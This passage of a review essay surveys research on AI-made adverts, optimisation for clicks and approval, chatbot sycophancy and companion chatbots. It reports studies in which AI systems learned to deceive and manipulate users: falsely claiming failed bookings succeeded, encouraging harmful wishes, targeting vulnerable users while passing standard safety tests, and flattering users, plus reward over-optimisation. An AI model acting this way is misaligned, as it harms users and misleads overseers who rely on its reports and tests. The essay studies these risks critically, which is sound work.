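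The AI adverts had also been selected. A researcher with no training in advertising picked them from the output of three language models, with pictures from Midjourney. The team regards its result as a lower bound because a professional might have chosen better, but even an amateur gains something by choosing the best of several attempts. In the team's earlier experiment, which used one-line texts from GPT-3.5, people chose AI adverts 51.1 per cent of the time, almost a tie.

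After choosing an advert, participants guessed which one AI had made. The AI advert won 50.3 per cent of the votes among those who guessed correctly and 71.5 per cent among those who didn't. Meguellati and colleagues call this gap of 21.2 points a detection penalty. It does not measure the effect of a label, because the researchers did not control who knew the advert's origin. People who liked an advert may have assumed that a human made it. The researchers also conclude that AI adverts won even when people recognised them, because 50.3 per cent is more than the 40.9 per cent that human adverts received overall. But among the people who recognised the AI advert, the vote was nearly tied, at 235 to 232.

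Telling people that an advert was made with AI seems to affect whether they click on it. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises experiments in which disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31.5 per cent. Without disclosure, adverts made entirely by AI drew up to 19 per cent more clicks than experts' adverts, but there was no significant gain when AI only modified an expert's advert.

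In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of adverts, which the company Taboola placed on news and other websites in the summer of 2023, when it introduced a free AI tool for advertisers. They found 4,633 adverts from cases in which an advertiser had launched both AI-generated and human-made images in the same campaign on the same day. Overall, the AI images had a click rate of 0.76 per cent and the human-made images 0.65 per cent, but these figures combine campaigns for very different products. When the researchers compared images within the same campaign, they found no clear difference.

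AI images got more clicks than real human-made images only when they looked human-made. Large faces and attractive composition made an image seem human-made, and intense colours made it seem artificial. The adverts carried no AI label, so Exner and colleagues suggest that merely suspecting an image is AI-made may put people off. The images that looked human-made may also have been better. Taboola's tool used Stable Diffusion 2, which is now very old, but the Technical University of Munich notes that adverts from newer generators still vary in how artificial they look.

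### Adverts optimised for clicks

Those AI adverts came from general-purpose generators. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an experiment in which Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura optimised AI adverts for clicks. Marketers for an outdoor-activities company generated background images of nature, rejected those that did not suit the brand, and tested others on Instagram. A program learned from the results which images were likely to attract clicks.

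The AI images selected for clicks had an average click rate of 0.98 per cent, compared with 0.78 per cent for AI images optimised for looks and 0.65 per cent for a professional designer's images. The comparison between the two AI sets is the most useful, because they came from the same kind of source but were optimised for different things.

Eighteen months later, the company compared the same AI images with its current human-designed campaign. The click rate was 3.38 per cent for the AI images and 3.24 per cent for the human designs, so the AI images' relative advantage had fallen from about 50 per cent to 4 per cent. The season and the human designs had both changed, so it is unclear whether the AI images had become less appealing or the new human designs were better.

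Meta tested a similar idea on text. Its advertising software can suggest new wordings for an advertiser's text, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the language model behind this feature was trained to attract clicks. The method was preference training, with clicks in place of people's ratings. The researchers used about 7 million pairs of human-written texts from otherwise identical adverts to train a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click rate. The language model then wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and the training made high-scoring texts more likely. The researchers deducted points for length and for moving too far from the original model.

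The reward model identified which of two texts had the higher click rate only about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If scores and click rates follow bell curves, this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Even this weak correlation is useful when there are many texts to choose from, since the highest-scoring of 100 would be expected to have a click rate about 0.55 standard deviations above average.

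From February to April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama, a new model trained on clicks, or a model trained only to imitate selected adverts. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 per cent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent of views. The published margin of error implies a plausible range of about 1 to 13 per cent for this increase. Both models were AI, so the test measured the effect of training on clicks, not whether AI writes better adverts than people.

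Some of the gain may have come from selection after training. Advertisers using AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more versions of their adverts, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from.

As AdLlama's training continued, the reward model's scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose an earlier version, with the help of a second reward model and a small number of human judgements. Over-optimisation can also spoil images designed for a predicted brain response.

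### What a click measures

A click shows that an advert caught someone's attention and usually that they wanted to see more. They may have felt moved, but they may also have been curious or needed the product. The advert studies did not record skin conductance or ask people to rate valence and arousal, so they are evidence about attention and preference rather than emotional intensity. The closest thing to a report of feeling is that Meguellati's participants described the AI adverts as "inspiring" 36 times. They also used the word "professional" 44 times, but that is praise for the workmanship.

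*AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* (Zaino) describes a study of 21,000 consumers in which personalised AI video adverts drew more clicks than image adverts or generic videos. The researchers warn that part of the effect may be due to novelty. If so, it should shrink as such videos become common.

Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to provide a steady signal. But clicks are not what most advertisers ultimately want, and an advert that drew clicks by arousing curiosity would score well under their method even if it sold nothing.

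### Emotional AI images on Facebook

Social media posts often appeal to emotion more openly. Miskolczi, in *The illusion of reality*, analysed 146 AI images from 12 Facebook pages and 8,922 comments on them. He had first removed about a fifth of the comments he collected, which seemed to come from bots. The most common images showed couples celebrating 50 or 60 years together (14 per cent), traditional country life (11.5 per cent), and elderly or poor people whom the viewer might join for coffee (10 per cent). Others showed someone whose birthday nobody had remembered.

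Most commenters responded as if the people were real. Birthday wishes made up 22 per cent of the comments, encouragement 20 per cent and religious messages 17 per cent. Miskolczi classed 520 comments, about 6 per cent, as sceptical or critical. Of these, 269 called the picture fake or AI-generated, and 84 questioned how someone had made the object in it.

Some commenters wrote that a picture had made them cry or reminded them of their grandparents. Such comments are better evidence of emotion than clicks, though a birthday greeting may only be polite. Few comments were sceptical, but this does not show that nearly everyone was fooled, because people who recognise a fake may scroll past without commenting. On the other hand, Miskolczi included only images with at least two kinds of visible flaw, such as extra fingers or floating objects, so he probably missed the most convincing ones.

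The study shows that people can respond warmly to pictures with visible errors, much as Chiu's participants were disturbed by car crashes that looked artificial. But it had no human-made images for comparison, and a real photograph of an old couple might have drawn the same comments, so the results don't show that AI images have any special emotional power.

Miskolczi attributes the lack of scepticism to several mental shortcuts. A picture of a devoted couple confirms what people already believe about love, and a farmyard may remind them of childhood. Their first emotional reaction may distract them from errors, and hundreds of friendly comments make doubt seem out of place. Miskolczi inferred these processes from the comments and did not test them.

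*Collective blindness as a side effect of good intentions*, a commentary on the study from Poznań University of Economics and Business, adds that anger seems to make people more critical than warmth does. There is very little evidence for this. Miskolczi reports weaker engagement or more scepticism for pictures about ethnic conflict and pictures of a child with a forgotten birthday, but each theme made up only 1 per cent of the images, or one or two pictures. He also lists "outrage bait", such as other forgotten birthdays, among the themes most effective at suppressing doubt.

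Such a difference is still plausible. People can respond to a warm picture with a kind word and lose nothing if the picture is fake, whereas they have a reason to dispute an accusation. But the earlier experiment on fallacies is weak evidence for the opposite, since frightened readers were the worst at identifying them. A proper test would show people equally realistic pictures that differed only in the emotion they were meant to arouse.

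### Spam pages

Many of these images come from content farms, businesses that produce large amounts of cheap material to attract visitors to pages with advertising. According to Miskolczi, a single farm may run several Facebook pages and share the same picture on all of them. He collected his sample by searching for posts similar to one about a doctor whose birthday nobody had remembered, and found several pages with nearly the same story.

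We would expect that repetition if page owners copied whatever got the most reactions. The Poznań commentary goes further and calls the mixture of themes a precisely calibrated formula. But Miskolczi counted how often each theme appeared and did not observe how the owners chose their pictures, so the owners may have tested hundreds of ideas or copied one another.

If bots write many of the comments, a page owner who keeps the most popular pictures may partly be selecting for what bots respond to. Real people may also see the bots' praise and join in. Miskolczi found that some people who recognised the pictures as fake still argued with the bots as if they were human.

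### Misinformation and children's videos

People don't necessarily find false news more worth sharing when AI produces it. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 785 people in three countries rated posts from a set of 8,925, reporting what emotions they felt, whether they believed each post and whether they would share it. Human-made posts scored higher than AI-made ones on a combined measure of belief and sharing, whether the posts were true or false.

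Emotion may help some AI posts overcome this disadvantage. Shen and colleagues took 100 posts that participants thought very likely to be AI-generated, and compared the 50 that people were most willing to share with 50 that they hardly wanted to share. The more shareable posts had a stronger emotional impact, but they also seemed more trustworthy and had pictures that matched the text better, so emotion may not have been the reason people wanted to share them.

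This study measured emotion more directly than the advert studies did, but it recorded what people said they would share rather than what they actually shared. How far a real post spreads also depends on who sees it first and how the platform ranks it. A false story can reach millions because one popular account repeats it, even if most readers find it dull.

The evidence of harm is weaker still for children's videos. Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026) reports a surge of repetitive and sometimes violent AI videos aimed at children on TikTok and YouTube. The number of videos does not show how much children watch them, as the gap between uploads and streams on Deezer illustrates. To measure that, researchers would need viewing-time data that separate children from adults and automated accounts.

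The harm in the headline is conjecture, as the word "could" indicates. Even if children who watched many of these videos did worse at school, the cause might be less sleep or more time alone with a screen. Stronger evidence would come from following children over time, or from an experiment that replaced the videos with slower, human-made programmes and then measured attention and behaviour.

### Deception as a by-product

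In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether optimising messages for an audience's approval also makes them less truthful. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

A model wrote two messages about each item. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 people with different life stories, who commented on the messages and voted for one. Both training methods taught the first model to write like the winning messages, and one also trained it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. GPT-4o then checked their messages about 1,024 new items per task for falsehoods and other problems.

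The table gives the results for the second method. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the simulated audience liked the trained model no better than the untrained one.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
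| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% |
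| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, though most rose only slightly. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, refers to Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false information rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024. Llama's posts became more accurate while also winning more votes, so posts can become more successful without becoming more deceptive. The paper's summary pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

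Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article said at least 78. Such inventions make a message more specific, which may be why the audience preferred it.

Populist rhetoric is the closest thing to emotional intensity in these results. Text from one untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while text from the trained versions referred to the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. But El and Zou used GPT-4o to assess only the wording, and did not measure whether readers became angry. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, education and income instead of life stories, populism and misrepresentation rose again on average. Election disinformation did not, and encouragement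 of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The gains in appeal seem to carry over to real people, at least for sales. People chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. This doesn't show that the false claims caused the preference, because the trained pitches may also have been livelier or clearer. El and Zou suggest that real audiences might react badly to invented claims that a simulated audience can't check. But in the political conversations described earlier, people were poor at noticing false claims.

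No one has yet done the same test with clicks from real users. Jiang and colleagues did not report whether AdLlama's texts were less accurate than those of the model it replaced. Fact-checkers could find out by comparing both models' suggestions with the advertisers' original texts.

Some companies already restrict this kind of training, but unevenly. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's service, OpenAI rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

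## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A developer can train a chatbot on whether users press a thumbs-up button, send a heart or keep talking. Unlike an advert, a chatbot answers one person at a time, and the conversation often reveals what that person hopes to hear. The best-documented risk is sycophancy.

### How preference training works

Developers usually train chatbots much as Meta trained its advert writer, but they use people's choices between replies instead of clicks. The reward model's score for a reply is called the reward. Training also penalises the chatbot for moving far from its starting behaviour, because the reward model is less reliable for replies unlike those that people compared.

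If training balanced the reward against the penalty perfectly, the result would follow this formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we have to rescale the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly training resists change.

Suppose that 5 per cent of a chatbot's replies are flattering, that these receive 0.5 more reward than plain ones, and that β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the flattering share by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which gives 7.42. The plain share stays at 0.95. After rescaling, 7.42/(7.42 + 0.95), or about 89 per cent, of replies are flattering.

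Raters don't need a strong preference for flattery to produce this result. In the most common type of reward model, a score advantage of 0.5 for the flattering reply means that raters choose it 62 per cent of the time. A chatbot that copied their votes would flatter in 62 per cent of its replies, but training favours the higher-scoring reply each time. The table shows the share of flattering replies after training, from a starting share of 5 per cent.

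| Raters who prefer the flattering reply | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 52% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| 55% | 7% | 28% | 74% |
| 62% | 13% | 89% | Over 99% |

Real training only approximates this optimum. A kind of reply that the chatbot almost never gave before this training will stay rare unless its reward is very high.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with the user. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training.) They took factual questions in which the user had a wrong answer in mind, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. (The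 paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.)

They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. When they had more replies to choose from, the one they kept agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what people reward.

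Raters may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, but they did not test this. Professional raters usually judge replies to someone else's question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

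The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably made the problem worse. The company did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the ratings reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase in sycophancy that reward caused.

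Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users had liked it. Their approval was a poor safeguard because the training had rewarded the same kind of approval.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to delay a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for volunteers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published just after the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and says the company will weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings.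 *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of these ratings risky because how they can go wrong is poorly understood.

### Training on long conversations and hearts

Two years earlier, a smaller company, Chai Research, had openly optimised its chatbots to keep people talking. The chatbots on its app play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation after a given reply. The chatbot, based on the language model GPT-J, then wrote several replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot itself.

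Selecting replies in this way made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and increased the share of new users who kept returning by more than 30 per cent. GPT-J is now very old, but the experiment shows how much selection alone can achieve. People presumably came back because they liked something about the conversations. Neither figure measures whether the extra time did them any good, which matters more when users grow emotionally attached.

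Meta tried a more direct signal of affection, the heart that users can give a chatbot's reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the company trained a reward model on a million replies from its Meta AI chatbot to predict which ones would get a heart. Only about one message in a thousand received one. The team then trained versions of a Llama 3 model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and tested them on the public.

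A version that gave the heart reward a small weight received 9.7 per cent more hearts than a version trained without it, and one that gave it three times that weight received 28 per cent more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model also repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often send a heart as they end a conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with hearts. Training then exaggerated the goodbye, much as Tinbergen and Perdeck exaggerated the markings on a gull's bill.

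Han and colleagues say the 28 per cent gain came without a loss of helpfulness or safety, but their own scores for both fell. Helpfulness fell furthest in the version that gained the most hearts. Safety fell partly because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' approval could produce serious manipulation, not just a mild side effect like a bubbly tone. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards replies that the simulated users had rated highly and away from those rated poorly.

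| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Good news, when the booking had failed without their knowledge | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
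| Political questions | Agreement with their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the chatbot rarely behaved this way except when giving advice on risky acts, but it did so within a few rounds of training. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one more than three times the chatbot's size, also became more harmful.

In those tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2 per cent did. The descriptions of these users suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and to give the rest appropriate advice. It learned to tell the two groups apart even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

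The formula for preference training helps to explain this targeting because the formula applies to each conversation separately. If the chatbot can tell two kinds of user apart, disapproval from the 98 per cent doesn't cancel the reward from the vulnerable 2 per cent. Standard tests can miss this targeting. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxic language as before training.

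The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy experiment, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could lead a developer to believe wrongly that the chatbot was safe.

The team also had GPT-4o mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

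The size of the real danger is uncertain because the users were simulated. The researchers decided in advance what these users would reward, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many people give it. Real users may also be harder to tell apart than simulated ones, whose descriptions reveal their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues call their setup for advice on risky acts unrealistic, because simulated users who went ahead always had a good experience. They also cite a study from the same period in which models trained on real people's judgements learned to mislead those people about factual and coding questions.

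Later evidence from real conversations makes the concern more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some, Claude agreed with users who believed they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote dozens of romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged.

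In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with complaints such as "it wasn't me". These correlations come from people who chose to give a rating. They show that users can give a thumbs-up to advice they later regret, but not that training on approval caused the replies.

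### How flattery affects people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the most widely discussed experiments on this question. The team first gave 11 language models requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

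In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI reply that either took their side or found them at fault. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

| Response (7-point scale) | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
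| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering AI's replies about 9 per cent higher for quality than the critical AI's, and were about 13 per cent more willing to use the flattering AI again. They described it as objective or fair just as often as other people described the critical one that way. But people can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32).

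Cheng and colleagues' experiments exaggerate the harm of flattery because they compared a flattering AI with one instructed to condemn the user, and some of the difference may come from people who backed down when criticised. A later experiment with 1,099 people compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. After one conversation, the flattering AI had not clearly made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

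That experiment is part of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which mainly examines longer use. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI to talk to. Those with the flattering AI felt better and more understood after their conversations than those with the neutral one. But they did not feel more understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7, d = 0.20). They spent just as much time with others.

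Participants felt 0.13 points less understood by the flattering AI than by the people in their lives, and 0.56 points less understood by the neutral AI. By that measure the flattering AI was not a superstimulus, although it came close after only three weeks and with no memory of earlier conversations.

### When flattery does not push people further

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophantic advice makes people's choices more extreme. The study used 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to an AI or did not, and then made their choice. Of 249 experts who predicted the outcome, 82 per cent thought the AI would push the choices of people with opposite leanings further apart.

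The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet after talking to it, people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had not talked to an AI. The AI also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Its advice still contained useful facts and some arguments for the other side, and people seem to have allowed for the slant.

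When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be even more sycophantic, it brought people's choices closer together by a smaller amount, but did not clearly push them further apart than they were without AI. These results deserve weight because the experiment included a group without AI and covered many kinds of decision. But the tasks were short and impersonal, and someone dividing a small sum with a stranger has less reason to want reassurance than someone who has just quarrelled with a sister.

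People also rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose the flattering AI over a neutral and a challenging one. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared an extra-flattering AI with an ordinary one that was already flattering. People may prefer some flattery to none but tire of it when there is more, just as Ross-Smith's gull chicks pecked most at a bill of moderate thickness.

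### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Recent measurements suggest that sycophancy is still common but isn't steadily increasing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary AI in the experiment, and newer models were no worse than older ones. But the test covered only the first reply, and a chatbot that begins with a balanced answer may abandon it when the user objects.

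In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested the effects of such pressure. They told GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, or gave it no special instructions. All four versions scored between 53 and 54 per cent on ordinary knowledge questions, but their behaviour differed far more when a simulated user had its own view.

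| Instructions | Accepted the user's assumptions | Correct after repeated challenges | Gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | 0.34 |
| None | 50% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 0.24 |

The last column comes from 198 people who drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one version of the AI. An AI grader scored their drafts, and the final quality did not clearly differ between versions. In a separate study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with the AI. They were less satisfied with the objective version than with the strongly sycophantic one and rated it lower for respect (3.66 versus 4.47 out of 5). The ordinary version scored about as well as the sycophantic ones.

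The ratings may reflect the objective version's manner as much as its opinions, because the instructions changed both. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so no one in these studies knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Still, a company that chose among the four versions by satisfaction alone would have rejected the one that best withstood pressure.

The objective version needed only different instructions, which developers can change without retraining a model. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now often train models on artificial examples based on written principles as well as on human ratings, though human ratings still play a central role. In their own tests, even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred replies that could undermine a user's judgement.

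Shapira and colleagues propose deducting reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, a deduction of 0.5 would cancel the advantage of flattery, which would stay at 5 per cent. They derived the smallest deduction needed but did not train a chatbot with it. The method also needs a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement, and a chatbot could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

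### Approval and real help

People also approve of replies because they are useful, so preference training makes useful replies more common too. At Meta, replies that scored well for hearts also tended to score well for helpfulness. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the reward was higher for correcting the user on most questions. Approval is therefore some evidence that a reply was helpful.

To separate the two, researchers need a measure of help that doesn't depend on how the conversation felt. The accuracy of people's decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is one such measure, and it supports the view that ordinary chatbots help despite their flattery. The email scores are another, and they show no benefit from more agreeable feedback, although the emails may have been too easy to reveal one.

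Ibrahim and colleagues found that, after discussing a personal problem, people rated a flattering AI higher than a neutral one for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73) and for emotional support (d = 0.54). They did not rate it clearly higher for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07).

Feeling supported can benefit users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, found that some users valued its validation as a kind of therapy. Others lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on empty praise. For them, the value of the support depended on whether it was sincere or at least accurate.

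Asking for ratings later can also help developers distinguish useful answers from ones that merely please users. A traveller who wrongly believes that a chatbot has booked a flight will be pleased with it until they reach the airport. Asking for the rating after the trip would avoid rewarding the false claim. Personal advice is harder to check, because someone who never apologises to a friend may never find out how the friend would have responded.

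Counting how many users return is a poor substitute for asking them, perhaps a month later, whether they followed the chatbot's advice and would do so again. Meta found that new users who sent more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later, but people return to flattering chatbots as well as useful ones.

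## Companion chatbots and emotional attachment

Companion chatbots offer an ongoing relationship rather than help with a task. On apps such as Replika and Character.AI, people can talk for months to the same artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Most of these apps earn money from adverts, subscriptions or paid extras, so they gain when users stay longer or keep coming back.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, comes close to calling AI companions superstimuli. The argument starts from attachment theory, which holds that people under stress have an inborn tendency to seek comfort from someone reliable. AI companions may trigger this tendency unusually strongly because they combine features that people rarely find together. They reply, seem to empathise, approve of what the user feels, do not judge and are always available.

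In surveys that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. However, these were active users, and people who feel nothing for a companion app soon stop using it. To find out how such a chatbot affects people in general, researchers have to choose at random who talks to it.

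### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when a gambler who no longer enjoys playing still wants to play.

The closest human evidence for a superstimulus in conversation would be people wanting more of a conversation while enjoying it less and gaining nothing else from it. Their response would then be stronger than the conversation's value to them justifies, like that of a gull chick pecking at a rod that never feeds it. Strong attachment to a chatbot is not enough evidence, because people also become attached to friends who are good for them.

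### A month with a friendlier or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship, through behaviours such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have had its own experiences, and showing interest in the user as a friend.

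A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers. The team used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, to find a list of numbers that pushes the model towards the first kind. This list is called a steering vector. They added it at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta:

new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector

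The number λ (lambda) is the dose. At 0 the model behaves normally, at 1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Written instructions could also make a chatbot warmer, but users can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In the team's tests, such requests changed the instructed models' behaviour by about 4 points on a ten-point scale and the steered model's by less than 0.25.

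In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), either emotional or political topics, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones.

| Response (0–100 scale unless stated) | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
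|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, possibly chance | No clear change |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Benefit shrank |
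| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | Measured before and after |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, possibly chance | Measured before and after |

Over the weeks, the warm chatbots became less engaging and the cold ones became more engaging. Yet people with a warm chatbot grew sadder about their conversations ending and more interested in AI companionship, while their wellbeing did not measurably improve. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking.

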